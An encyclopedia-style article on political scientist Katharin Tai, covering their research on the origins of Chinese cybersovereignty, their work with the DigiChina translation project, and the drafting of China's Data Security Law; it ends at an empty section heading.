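# Katharin Tai: career and work on Chinese internet and data policy

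## Education, journalism and doctoral research at MIT

Katharin Tai is a German political scientist and journalist who studies how the Chinese government manages the internet and data, both at home and in its dealings with other states. They have been a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since at least 2022 and have also worked as a freelance reporter in Taipei. Tai co-wrote a research article on cybersovereignty, the Chinese government's claim that each state has sovereign authority over the internet within its borders. They have contributed to DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents, and have given conference talks on how the West describes technology in Asia. Katherine Tai, US Trade Representative under President Joe Biden, and Catherine Tai of the Center for International Private Enterprise in Washington are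 different people.

Tai took a BA in Euro-Asia relations at Sciences Po in Paris and then an MPhil in international relations at Oxford. MIT Political Science's profile page, *Katharin Tai*, lists both degrees without dates. Tai's work at Oxford focused on Chinese cyber diplomacy, according to DigiChina's author page, *Katharin Tai*. The term refers roughly to what Chinese officials seek from other governments and international bodies when negotiating the rules of the internet.

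### Who sets the rules for the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, many of them privately owned. They can exchange traffic only because their operators follow a few shared arrangements. Two networks must not claim the same block of addresses, a name such as example.org must lead to the same site wherever someone types it, and the software at both ends of a connection must follow the same technical protocols. In the narrow sense, internet governance means maintaining these arrangements. In the wider sense, which a UN summit in Tunis adopted in 2005, it also covers how people use the internet, including crime, privacy and what anyone may publish.

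The narrow part involves politics as well as administration. The root zone, a single file at the top of the naming system, lists every top-level domain (.com, .de, .cn) and the servers that answer for it. If an entry vanished from that file, the sites under it would soon become unreachable by name for most of the world. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the root zone and the distribution of addresses. Until October 2016 it did so under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and China was one of the governments that objected to the US government's special position.

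ICANN is the standard example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments run shared technical systems together. A new policy on domains such as .com starts in a council of domain name sellers, other businesses and non-commercial users, and the board of directors then votes on it. Governments have their own committee, but it can only advise, and the board can reject its advice if it explains why.

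Member states control the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraphy. Each state has one vote when the members revise the ITU's treaties. Companies and universities can join the groups that write technical standards, but they cannot vote on treaties. The ITU deals with radio frequencies, satellite orbits and telecommunication standards. It does not run the domain name system, though some governments have wanted the ITU, or states generally, to have a larger role in it. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states backed a draft that would have given states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but they withdrew it. China and 88 other states signed the milder treaty that the conference produced, while the United States and most of Europe refused.

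The two camps overlap, though. Chinese officials sit on ICANN's government committee, Chinese firms write internet standards alongside American ones, and the US government campaigned hard for the American who succeeded the ITU's Chinese secretary-general in 2023. Governments look for the forum that suits them, and much of cyber diplomacy is about which forum to use.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates and enforces the country's internet and data policy. It took its present form in 2014 as the working office of a Communist Party group that Xi Jinping chairs, and it is also a regulator that can issue binding rules and fine companies. It polices online content and has to coordinate ministries with their own responsibilities in the field, such as the industry ministry, which licenses telecom operators, and the public security ministry, which pursues cybercrime.

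The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, illustrates the CAC's reach. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and within the week it ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan (roughly 1.2 billion US dollars at the time).

### Reporting and analysis

Tai has written about this field for both newspaper readers and specialists. Tai's undated DigiChina biography probably predates the doctorate, because it describes Tai as a freelance journalist and analyst in Taipei and doesn't mention MIT. At that time, they covered Asia, especially China, for various German publications.

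According to MIT's profile, which gives no titles, Tai wrote more specialised analysis of Chinese cyber diplomacy for New America, a think tank in Washington, and for the Cyber China Project at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Some of the New America work may well be the same as Tai's work for DigiChina. According to CISAC's biography, *Graham Webster*, DigiChina began at New America, and Webster, its co-founder, brought it to Stanford in 2019.

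By 2022 Tai was combining journalism with the doctorate. That year they appeared on the programme of re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The conference's speaker biography, *Katharin Tai*, is the earliest dated mention of the MIT doctorate found so far, and it gives Tai's research subject as Chinese internet policy "both domestically and abroad". Tai's journalism, in German and English, covered the intersection of activism, technology and politics in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

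Tai was also helping to lead Fernostwärts (roughly, "towards the Far East"), a podcast and newsletter. The re:publica biography calls the podcast Germany's oldest on East Asia and the newsletter the only one in German about the region. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so both claims are probably self-description.

### The dissertation

Tai's fields at MIT are international relations and comparative politics, the branch of political science that compares how states work internally. The department's profile emphasizes international relations, specifically Chinese foreign policy and the overlap between international politics and internet policy. The dissertation appears to lean towards comparative politics, judging by the two public versions of its title.

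The earlier version dates from 2024, when Tai held a Taiwan Fellowship, a grant from Taiwan's foreign ministry that brings foreign scholars to the island for research. The fellowship's record, *Tai, Katharin*, lists the project as "The Bureaucratic Ghost in the High-Tech Machine", with a subtitle about how government bureaucracies shape, limit and enable "High-Tech Governance". A year later, the Berlin Program's *Fellows 2025/26* listed it as "The Paper Ghost in the High-Tech Machine", with "Digital Control" in place of "High-Tech Governance". Both titles adapt a phrase that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used in 1949 to mock the idea of the mind as something unseen that operates the body. In Tai's titles, the ghost seems to be the bureaucracy behind the technology.

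The move from "governance" to "control", and from "bureaucratic" to "paper", may reflect a specific puzzle, though a title is limited evidence. A government that wants to watch or steer people by computer has to work through the offices that hold the records, and those offices may not be up to it. Suppose a security ministry buys a machine to trace one person through the files of the police, the housing office and a state employer. The search works only if clerks in all three places wrote the name the same way, somebody has typed the old cards into the system, and the housing office is willing to share its files. With good registries, the machine adds a great deal to the ministry's power, but without them it is almost useless.

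The example is hypothetical. No abstract or chapter of the dissertation has been found, so Tai's argument and evidence are unknown.

In the 2024 plan, chapter 3 was to cover information technology and state power in "Cold War Autocracies", with Taiwan as the example. Taiwan is now a democracy, but the Kuomintang, the party that had lost the Chinese civil war, ruled it under martial law from 1949 to 1987, the decades when governments first adopted computers.

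The plural "autocracies" implies at least one more country, most likely East Germany. A copy of Tai's Bluesky profile from late 2025 lists East German computing alongside Chinese politics, technology policy and bureaucracy. The copy survives only on an aggregator site, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Tai also spent the 2025/26 academic year on a fellowship for German and European studies, which would be unusual for a thesis only about China and Taiwan.

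Neither title mentions China or the CAC. Given Tai's other work, the dissertation very likely covers China, but it is unclear how much of it concerns present-day Chinese agencies. The older cases have a practical advantage, since historians can read a large part of the East German state's files, while hardly anyone outside the CAC can read its internal papers.

### Fellowships and current position

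Two more grants followed the one from Taiwan. On 4 April 2025, MIT Political Science's *Headlines* reported that Tai had received a World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship. The Smith Richardson Foundation, an American funder, runs the annual competition for doctoral research in fields including American foreign policy, international relations and international security, according to the department's notice about another winner, *PhD student Daniel Cebul receives World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*. The award suggests that the foundation considered Tai's project relevant to world politics.

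With the other grant, Tai was a dissertation fellow of the Berlin Program for Advanced German and European Studies at Freie Universität Berlin from 1 October 2025 to 31 August 2026. Tai was the only political scientist among that year's dissertation fellows; the others' subjects included the painter Sigmar Polke and East German literature. According to the Berlin Program's *New Cohort of Fellows 2025/26* (2025), the research colloquium where fellows discuss their work is central to the scheme.

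Tai's activities since then are less clear. MIT's website still listed them as a PhD student in April 2026, in the middle of the Berlin year. MIT Political Science's *Congratulations Political Science graduates!* names the ten people who received doctorates from the department in fall 2025 and spring 2026, and Tai is not among them. A degree awarded in September 2026 would have come too late for that list, but no notice of one has come to light, nor has any announcement of a job after the Berlin fellowship ended. The last position the public record supports is doctoral researcher at MIT, as of August 2026.

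## Research on the origins of Chinese cybersovereignty, 2017 to 2022

In March 2017 Tai, then a master's student at Oxford, spoke about cybersovereignty at an ICANN meeting in Copenhagen. The meeting ran from 10 to 16 March, according to CircleID's *CAICT Holds ICANN 58 China Internet Community Readout Session* (2017). Tai's slides, *Cybersovereignty as a Narrative in Chinese Foreign Policy*, consist of a title page, the question "What is Cybersovereignty?" and a page of contact details. No transcript has been found, so the title is the only clue to the argument. "Narrative" suggests that Tai already saw the term more as a way of presenting Chinese policy than as a policy in itself. The subject was topical because the Chinese government had published a strategy for international cooperation on cyberspace on 1 March. Its stated goal, in the text China Daily published as *International strategy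 of cooperation on cyberspace* (2017), begins with safeguarding the country's sovereignty.

Five years later, Tai published a full argument with Yuan Yi Zhu, a researcher at Oxford. In *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, they argue that the idea was shaped more by China's long history with the word "sovereignty" than by its authoritarian government. Their survey of Chinese government websites dates from 2017, the year of the Copenhagen talk, so the article probably grew out of Tai's Oxford research. They presented it at a conference in Toronto in 2019, and it appeared online in January 2022.

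### A doctrine without a definition

Chinese officials had promoted cybersovereignty abroad since 2014, but specialists disagreed about what it required. Tai and Zhu compare three interpretations. Nigel Inkster took it to mean that information should flow freely only as far as national sovereignty and security allow. Jon Lindsay described an agreement between states to stay out of each other's "information space". Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology law at Leiden, found three separate claims: that governments have sovereign rights online, that they stand above companies and all other non-state actors, and that states are equal in internet governance. A Chinese-language news site run from Washington, for example, would violate the agreement Lindsay described, but Creemers's third claim, about the equality of states, has no bearing on it.

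Tai and Zhu find no Chinese plan to rebuild the institutions that run the internet, so they reject the common reading of cybersovereignty as such a plan. China backed the failed attempt in 2012 to give the ITU a larger role, but Tai and Zhu see no major attempt at reform after that. Chinese companies had become active in writing technical standards under the existing system, from which China profits. An overhaul would put those gains at risk and would probably fail.

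Tai and Zhu disagree with scholars who treat cybersovereignty as a norm, a general rule for how states should behave, which China wants others to adopt. They object that nobody can follow a rule without knowing what it forbids. They also point out that most of the supposed content of cybersovereignty exists under other names. For example, Chinese governments have pursued independence from foreign technology through industrial policy for decades.

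Tai and Zhu recognize that other states also claim authority online. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to disclose data stored abroad, and European authorities enforce bans on Nazi symbols. They place China towards the far end of a scale of state intervention, and add that governments also differ over which kinds of intervention are legitimate.

### The documents and the counts

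To find out what Chinese writers meant by cybersovereignty, Tai and Zhu used the political scientist Allen Carlson's distinction between official definitions of sovereignty, debate among policy elites, and what the government does in practice. They studied the official texts and the elite debate but not practice, because they argued that one has to know what a concept means before deciding which policies carry it out.

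To study official usage, they searched the websites of five government bodies for *wangluo zhuquan*, the usual Chinese term for cybersovereignty. They found 73 mentions on the CAC's site, 38 on the Foreign Ministry's, 16 on the Defence Ministry's, 8 on the industry ministry's and 5 on the Ministry of Public Security's. To study elite debate, they read 133 articles from the print edition of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and 199 pieces from the Cyber Strategy Forum, a series the newspaper republished from the journal *China Information Security*. They noted each passage that defined the term or tied it to a policy.

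They also counted yearly mentions in *People's Daily* and CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic journals. They found only two mentions before 2010, both in journals.

| Year | *People's Daily* (print) | Journals (CNKI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 5 |
| 2012 | 2 | 9 |
| 2013 | 5 | 13 |
| 2014 | 15 | 33 |
| 2015 | 14 | 64 |
| 2016 | 44 | 132 |
| 2017 | 23 | 144 |
| 2018 | 15 | 72 |
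| 2019 | 13 | 95 |

The newspaper column adds up to 131, two short of the 133 articles the authors say they surveyed, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern. Mentions rose steeply and later fell, though journal mentions recovered somewhat in 2019.

### Compound sovereignty

Tai and Zhu's own explanation starts from the way Chinese officials and scholars habitually attach "sovereignty" to the name of a policy field, as in education sovereignty, cultural sovereignty, currency sovereignty or judicial sovereignty. Tai and Zhu call these terms compound sovereignties. Taken literally, the terms add little. "Education sovereignty", for example, is only the claim that China may regulate what its schools teach, which hardly any government would dispute.

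Tai and Zhu draw on scholars who treat sovereignty as a speech act, an utterance that changes something by being made, as a promise does. The word is useful because an official who says "this is a matter of sovereignty" claims final authority over the matter and casts outside critics as intruders.

Appeals to sovereignty carry unusual force in China because of how the concept arrived there. Until the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese rulers thought in terms of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a world ordered around China and its emperor. They adopted the European concept of sovereignty just as foreign powers were taking parts of China's own sovereignty away. Under what Chinese writers call the unequal treaties, China gave up territory and control of its tariffs, and foreigners in China were often exempt from Chinese courts. Both the Republic, founded in 1912, and the People's Republic made recovering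 sovereignty a national mission, and reformers even used it to justify introducing Western-style medicine. The Communist Party has relied on this theme more heavily since the 1990s, as class struggle no longer convincingly justifies its rule.

Tai and Zhu divide the use of a compound into three stages. First, the state sees a threat to its authority over some field, often from growing foreign influence. It then reasserts that authority by declaring the field a matter of sovereignty. Finally, it gains legitimacy at home, because its actions in the field now count as defending the nation.

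Education sovereignty fits this sequence well. Academics had used the term since at least the 1990s, but it attracted little notice. After Xi Jinping came to power in 2012 and began a campaign against "Western values", the term spread through official and semi-official writing. The government endorsed it in 2016 during a crackdown on foreign curricula and international schools, whose popularity had begun to worry officials.

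### The White Paper of 2010

In a speech in January 2010, Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, announced that internet freedom would be a priority of American foreign policy and criticised China by name for censorship. According to Tai and Zhu, the Chinese government did not invoke sovereignty at first. An editorial in *People's Daily*, under a pseudonym that the newspaper reserves for authoritative comment on foreign policy, attacked the speech as a bid for American hegemony.

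By June the government had changed its line. Its White Paper *The Internet in China* declared the internet within Chinese territory subject to Chinese sovereignty and called on others to respect this. It did not mention Clinton, but it defended several practices she had attacked, especially censorship. Tai and Zhu read it as a rebuttal and as an escalation, given how much weight Chinese leaders attach to sovereignty.

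Their most telling evidence is a misquotation. Chinese sources reported that Clinton had supported a flow of information "free from state sovereignty". She had not said this, and none of her speeches on internet freedom mentioned state sovereignty. Chinese authors repeated the phrase as proof of American intentions. One was Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, which filters foreign websites. Clinton's Chinese critics interpreted her comments on free speech and human rights as an attack on the state. Tai and Zhu suggest that language helped blur the distinction between human rights and sovereignty, because the Chinese words for them (*renquan* and *zhuquan*) share *quan*, which can mean either a right or power.

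The gain in legitimacy is easiest to see with censorship, which many Chinese internet users dislike. If the government presents blocking websites as a defence against foreign encroachment, it can use this unpopular policy as evidence that it is standing up for the country. This is plausible, but Tai and Zhu offer no survey or other measure of whether the Chinese public accepted the argument.

### Lu Wei's campaign

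For four years after the White Paper, different parts of the government used the term "cybersovereignty" for their own ends. Writers close to the army equated it with defence against online attacks. Commentators from the Foreign Ministry, who wrote less often, used it to mean an equal voice for states in international bodies. Both aims were older than the internet, so neither group needed the term.

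That changed in 2014, when the CAC was created with Lu Wei as its first director. In June Lu presented a version of Chinese internet policy tailored to a foreign audience at an ICANN meeting in London, and that summer *People's Daily* published a discussion among scholars about cybersovereignty. In November the CAC held its first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, which centred on cybersovereignty. Xi Jinping addressed the subject there a year later.

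The night before the closing ceremony of the first Wuzhen conference, the organisers slipped a declaration under participants' hotel room doors that called, among other things, for respect for the "Internet sovereignty of all countries". Tai and Zhu cite the episode as a sign that nobody had planned a serious campaign to win over foreigners. It looked to them like domestic propaganda, in which a new slogan can appear on posters across the country before anyone has settled its meaning.

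Lu's campaign made the term prominent but no more precise. Tai and Zhu found that in the CAC's own texts and the Cyber Strategy Forum, it referred to the state's supreme power to make law, independence from foreign technology and the blocking of harmful information. Other writers used it to mean staying connected to the rest of the world, or the free flow of data that Chinese technology companies needed. These meanings can conflict. Tai and Zhu conclude that the vagueness was deliberate, because the authorities did little to correct it in over ten years. But neglect or rivalry between agencies could have had the same result, and the article contains no internal document that would settle the matter.

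Lu lost his post in June 2016, and prosecutors later charged him with corruption. Tai and Zhu write that *People's Daily* then did not mention cybersovereignty for 15 months, which they take as a sign of how closely the term had become associated with him.

The yearly figures make a fifteen-month silence hard to believe. If it ran from June 2016 to September 2017, the newspaper must have printed all 44 of its 2016 mentions in the first half of the year, three times as many as in the whole of 2015, and all 23 of its 2017 mentions in the last few months. Counting from November 2017, when the party announced its investigation of Lu, fits even worse, because the silence would then cover all of 2018, a year with 15 mentions. Perhaps the gap is in the newspaper's online archive and the table counts the print edition. Tai and Zhu say in a footnote that later censorship may have created the gap.

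### Timing, missing documents and regime type

Deleted documents affect other numbers too. Tai and Zhu repeated their survey in 2019 and 2020 and found that some CAC publications seemed to have disappeared. The CAC's lead over the ministries is probably real, since deletions of CAC texts could only have made it look smaller. The decline after Lu's fall is less certain, because officials may remove pages that quote a disgraced colleague. However, the journal counts, which come from a separate database, also halve between 2017 and 2018.

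The choice of search term may matter more than the deletions. The White Paper used *hulianwang zhuquan* ("internet sovereignty"), and the Cybersecurity Law of November 2016 uses *wangluo kongjian zhuquan* ("cyberspace sovereignty"). A search for *wangluo zhuquan* finds neither. Some of the apparent decline after 2016 could therefore reflect officials switching from Lu's slogan to the phrase in the new law.

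The case for Clinton's speech as the trigger rests largely on timing. The White Paper followed within five months and answered several of her points, so some connection is likely. But in the same month as the speech, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, which was at least as direct a challenge to the government's authority. Mentions of the term also barely changed in 2010 and 2011. They took off only in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 and the founding of the CAC. The speech may explain why sovereignty entered an official document, but not the campaign around the term four years later.

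Chinese writers had also made the argument long before she spoke. Thumfart (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty in China, Russia, and India*, traces it to debates at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, when poorer countries demanded "cultural sovereignty" against the dominance of Western media. In 1998 Gong Wenxiang of Peking University cited those debates in an essay on "information sovereignty". By 2006 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, was linking information security to non-interference. Tai and Zhu acknowledge earlier Chinese versions of the idea, and their first stage allows for an old compound gaining new prominence. Still, Thumfart's evidence weakens their account of a domestic slogan that reached diplomacy only in 2014.

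Separating the effects of history from those of regime type is harder. Tai and Zhu started from existing compounds and found a foreign threat behind each. A proper test would also need fields in which foreign pressure produced no compound, and states that share only one of two Chinese traits, colonial grievances or authoritarian government. The Republic of China used sovereignty in much the same way before 1949, so the habit is older than Communist rule. But the Republic was a one-party state for about two decades, which makes it a poor control. Democracies have since adopted similar language, so authoritarian rule is evidently not necessary for it. Xinchuchu Gao, in *An attractive alternative* (2022), notes that the EU wants "digital sovereignty" to protect its market from American and Chinese technology companies.

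Tai and Zhu write that a historical explanation is compatible with authoritarian use of the idea, and that the flexibility of compounds makes such use easy. On this view, history explains the choice of word and its appeal in China, while the party-state's interests explain much of what officials do with it. This claim is more modest and better supported by the evidence than the article's opening claim that cybersovereignty is a Chinese rather than an authoritarian phenomenon.

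### Creemers's reading and the official definition

In *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, Creemers (2020) finds more substance in the doctrine. Besides the three claims about how states should behave, he describes a practical side, which is what a state needs to make its sovereignty effective even if others reject the idea. China has tried to keep data and companies inside its borders, to replace foreign technology with Chinese products, and to invest in research and industry. Its dependence on foreign technology was considerable; a party journal claimed in 2014 that 95.6 per cent of operating systems in the country were foreign.

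Creemers also draws on history, citing the 1919 Paris peace conference, which handed German concessions in Shandong to Japan over China's protests, and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which convinced Chinese leaders that the West wanted to bring them down. He concludes that sovereignty in the Chinese sense is mainly about protecting the country's political structure, so regime survival has a larger place in his account than in Tai and Zhu's.

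The two accounts differ most clearly on what counts as cybersovereignty in practice. Tai and Zhu warn against treating every Chinese internet policy as its product, and the chronology supports them. The Great Firewall dates from the late 1990s, about a decade before the White Paper, so the government was already filtering the web when it adopted the term it used to justify doing so. Creemers has the stronger case on the content of the doctrine. The March 2017 strategy, which he quotes at length, claims jurisdiction over infrastructure and activities within a state's territory and the right to make internet policy without foreign interference. These claims are broad, but they make it roughly clear what the doctrine permits.

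Chinese institutions had also begun to work on a definition. In 2019 a group of them issued a first paper on the subject. China Daily (2019) reported that its presenters invited criticism from abroad and conceded that countries held different views. Wuhan University and two research institutes jointly published the second version, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020). The Chinese government followed with *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which defines sovereignty in cyberspace as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, activities and data in its territory. It also lists rights and obligations, and treats unauthorised entry into another state's networks as a breach of international law.

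CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, dates the Chinese government's paper to December 2021. The journal had accepted Tai and Zhu's article in June 2021 but published it in January 2022, so their statement that nobody had officially defined the norm was out of date when it appeared. The government's paper also contains the sort of rule for state behaviour that they had found missing, but does not define its exact content. For example, governments may bar foreign content that "seriously damages" their security or public interests, and each government decides what qualifies.

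### Scholarship and policy since 2022

No study from 2023 to 2026 that responds to Tai and Zhu by name has turned up so far, though a full citation search might well find some. Other scholars have continued to treat cybersovereignty as a norm. McKune and Ahmed (2018) had already suggested that China might try to turn it into a legal norm, and that its contradictions could limit its spread. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, address the vagueness by describing a "norm cluster", a loose and changing set of problems, values and recommended behaviour. Cybersovereignty is one of its three core values, alongside decision-making by governments through the UN and a balance between security and development. This answers part of Tai and Zhu's objection, since a cluster can tolerate some inconsistency. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any Chinese statement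 about the internet will fit somewhere in the cluster.

Tai and Zhu's conclusion that the international campaign was "remarkably unsuccessful" now looks too strong. Chen and Gao report that the Wuzhen conference became a permanent international organisation in 2022 and had 110 members from 23 countries and regions by June 2023, though they too consider China's ability to change global rules modest. *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) credits China's emphasis on cybersovereignty with a "pivotal role" in the digital laws of Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. Similar laws do not prove Chinese influence, however, because governments that want to censor have their own reasons for doing so. Tai and Zhu had also expected states with a traditional view of sovereignty to be more receptive.

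New terms built on "sovereignty" have since appeared. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes an emerging idea of "AI sovereignty", a nation's right to regulate artificial intelligence by its own values. In July 2026, the Chinese delegation to a UN meeting on digital security proposed "digital sovereignty" as a further principle. It includes every country's right to choose its own AI products without pressure to take sides, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

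The first two of Tai and Zhu's stages fit this case easily. Washington has pressed other governments to avoid Chinese technology, and Beijing has answered with a claim about sovereignty. But the paper addresses a different audience, foreign governments that may have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Any gain in legitimacy would therefore come largely from abroad, where Tai and Zhu thought the word "sovereignty" had much less force.

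## DigiChina and the translation of Chinese data law

Tai and Zhu could trace the word "sovereignty" through hundreds of Chinese articles because they read Chinese. Most people who debate policy towards China cannot read the language, so they rely on summaries or translations. DigiChina's translations of laws, regulations and speeches are free to read and often come with specialist analysis.

According to Stanford University's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, DigiChina began informally among people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to outsiders. They then approached New America for support. DigiChina's founders included Rogier Creemers, whose account of cybersovereignty differs from Tai and Zhu's, and Graham Webster, who was then working on US-China relations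 at Yale Law School and became the project's coordinator. Webster had previously covered the Chinese internet from Beijing for CNET News, according to CISAC, and is now DigiChina's editor-in-chief.

DigiChina's move to Stanford began in 2019 and took about two years. New America remained a partner, and new work still appeared on its website until March 2021, according to a notice from New America (2021). In October 2021, Stanford republished the archive, which goes back to 2017.

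By about 2020, more than 40 people had contributed to over 80 translations and analyses. Students worked alongside professors and industry analysts, and many contributed during time paid for by other employers. They could work quickly. On 30 November 2018, China's police ministry released draft rules on personal information, and three days later Sacks, Shi and colleagues (2018) published a full translation and foreword as *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules*. Four people translated the rules and three wrote the foreword; two people did both.

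Webster argues that the work is useful because the Chinese government publishes a great deal about its technology plans, though people in Washington often call its policy a secret. He also thinks that using phrases such as "AI arms race" and "decoupling" tends to prejudge how events will turn out. Published rules show what officials want companies to do and how they justify it, but not how strictly anyone will enforce the rules.

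American officials and their advisers use the translations. *In Their Own Words*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, recommends DigiChina and reposts its translation of China's national plan for artificial intelligence. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) relies on several DigiChina analyses to explain Chinese data rules to the commission, which advises Congress. It is much harder to establish whether any of this has changed a decision.

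### Tai's part in the project

Tai's author page confirms that they contributed to DigiChina but doesn't specify what they contributed. No translation or analysis with Tai's byline has been confirmed so far, nor has any date or co-author. Given Tai's work for Leiden, Creemers's university, the two probably had some contact, but that doesn't show that they translated anything together.

Tai may have helped translate the draft Data Security Law in July 2020, but without a confirmed list of translators, it is safer to credit DigiChina as a whole. The same applies to its translations of Chinese rules on algorithms and AI, none of which has a confirmed link to Tai.

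### The draft of July 2020

The Data Security Law regulates data handling on national security and public interest grounds, while a separate law on personal information deals with privacy. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, had planned the Data Security Law since September 2018, according to WilmerHale's *China Publishes Draft Data Security Law* (2020), and opened a draft of 51 articles to public comment on 3 July 2020.

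An earlier copy had appeared on the legislature's website and then disappeared. NPC Observer, a site that follows Chinese legislation, had republished it, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) used that text. When the official version returned, the deadline for comments had moved from 31 July to 16 August, which gave readers of English about six weeks to respond. Two days before the deadline, the US-China Business Council (2020) sent comments on behalf of more than 220 members, though it isn't known whether the council used DigiChina's translation.

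TechNode (2020) reported that Chinese data security experts criticised the draft Data Security Law for its lack of detail. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* (2020) predicted that clarifying the vaguer provisions could take years of further regulations.

The legislature passed the law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. All the provisions that most concerned foreign readers remained in the final text, though some were renumbered. The CAC cited the law, among others, when it fined Didi in 2022.

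| Subject | Draft | Law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct outside mainland China | Article 2 | Article 2 | Depends on where the activity happens, not who does it |
| Grading of data | Article 19 | Article 21 | New top category and central coordination |
| Retaliation | Article 24 | Article 26 | Very little |
| Access by Chinese authorities | Article 32 | Article 35 | Very little |
| Access by foreign authorities | Article 33 | Article 36 | Covers courts as well as police; specific fines |

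### Conduct outside China

Article 2 of the draft made organisations and individuals outside mainland China liable if their "data activities" harmed China's national security, the public interest, or the lawful interests of Chinese citizens or organisations. Data activities included collecting, storing, using and publishing data, and "data" meant any record, even on paper. A London research firm could in principle be liable for publishing estimates of China's grain reserves, though Chinese authorities would struggle to punish it if it had no staff, property or customers in China. DigiChina's analysts considered the article one of the most worrying in the draft for outsiders, but thought it might just as well never be used.

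DigiChina translated the Chinese term *jingnei* as "mainland territory". The term literally means "within the borders", but in laws like this one it normally excludes Hong Kong and Macau. DigiChina's wording makes clear that a company in Hong Kong counts as outside. This distinction mattered to readers in July 2020 because Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong only days earlier.

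In the English text reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security requirements, the adopted article applies to harmful data handling outside the mainland, whoever does it. It therefore covers a Chinese company's server in Singapore more clearly than the draft did. The list of activities also changed, with "transaction" removed and "transmission" added. "Publication" in the English version of the draft and "disclosure" in that of the adopted law translate the same Chinese word, *gongkai*.

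China has since also extended the reach of its Cybersecurity Law. According to Cory, the law used to cover overseas activities that harmed critical infrastructure in China, but since 1 January 2026 it has covered any overseas activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity.

### Important data

Article 19 of the draft required the state to grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. Regions and government departments would then draw up catalogues of "important data". An organisation holding such data would have to put someone in charge of data security and send regulators regular risk assessments, including the types and amounts of important data it held.

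The Cybersecurity Law already included the category of "important data" but did not define it. Draft guidance in 2017 listed 27 types, but specialists still found them vague. In 2019 the CAC proposed a definition in another draft regulation, which DigiChina translated in New America's *Translation* (2019). Data would count as important if its release could directly affect national or economic security, social stability or public health. Examples included unpublished government information and large-scale data on genetic health or mineral resources. Companies' internal records and personal information would generally not count.

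Under the older system, organisations mostly graded their own data. According to DigiChina's analysis, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helped design China's data rules, saw two problems with this. A company tends to consider the harm a leak would do to its own business and overlook the harm to everyone else. If companies sort their data differently, regulators also can't easily compare them. For example, a state-owned company might put all its staff records in one category, although some are personal information and others could reveal who works on a sensitive project.

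Local catalogues can create a similar problem, since two provinces may classify the same kind of data differently. The adopted law addresses this in part by having a central body coordinate a national catalogue, while regions and departments still write their own. It also adds "national core data", a category above important data for matters such as national security and critical parts of the economy. An organisation that breaks the rules on core data can be fined up to 10 million yuan, while the draft's highest fine for failing to protect data was 1 million.

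The law still doesn't define important data. Regulators began by defining it for particular industries, as CSIS's *How the Data Security Law Sets the Stage for the Tech Industry* describes. For cars, the category included geographical and traffic data from around military areas and government offices. A national standard for classifying data followed in March 2024, and the industry ministry's guidelines for industrial data took effect in April 2025, according to Cory.

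The important data category matters most to companies that want to send data abroad. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed its export rules, but important data still needs a security assessment. Companies must identify and declare their important data, but they don't have to apply for an assessment unless regulators have told them they hold some. Cory, citing a DigiChina analysis, regards these instructions as close to contradictory. Free trade zones offer more certainty. By June 2025 five of them had issued lists of restricted data covering 17 industries, and companies there can export unlisted data without the usual procedures.

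Agencies also compete for authority. In 2020 DigiChina's analysts expected conflicts between the CAC, the police ministry and regulators with commercial interests, such as the central bank. The draft created a new security review without naming the agency in charge. Cory reports that in January 2026 the CAC proposed its own classification of financial data, which would in effect replace the central bank's five-level system.

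Strict controls may also work against the law's other purpose of getting more economic value out of data. According to DigiChina's analysis, the draft was the first national law to call for data markets. China now has more than 20 state-led data exchanges. By mid-2023, those in Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan in trading, which is still very little compared with a data industry that the government valued at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024. Cory plausibly blames the security rules for much of the gap, but he also describes unresolved questions about who owns data, which would hold back trading even under looser rules.

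### Requests from police and courts

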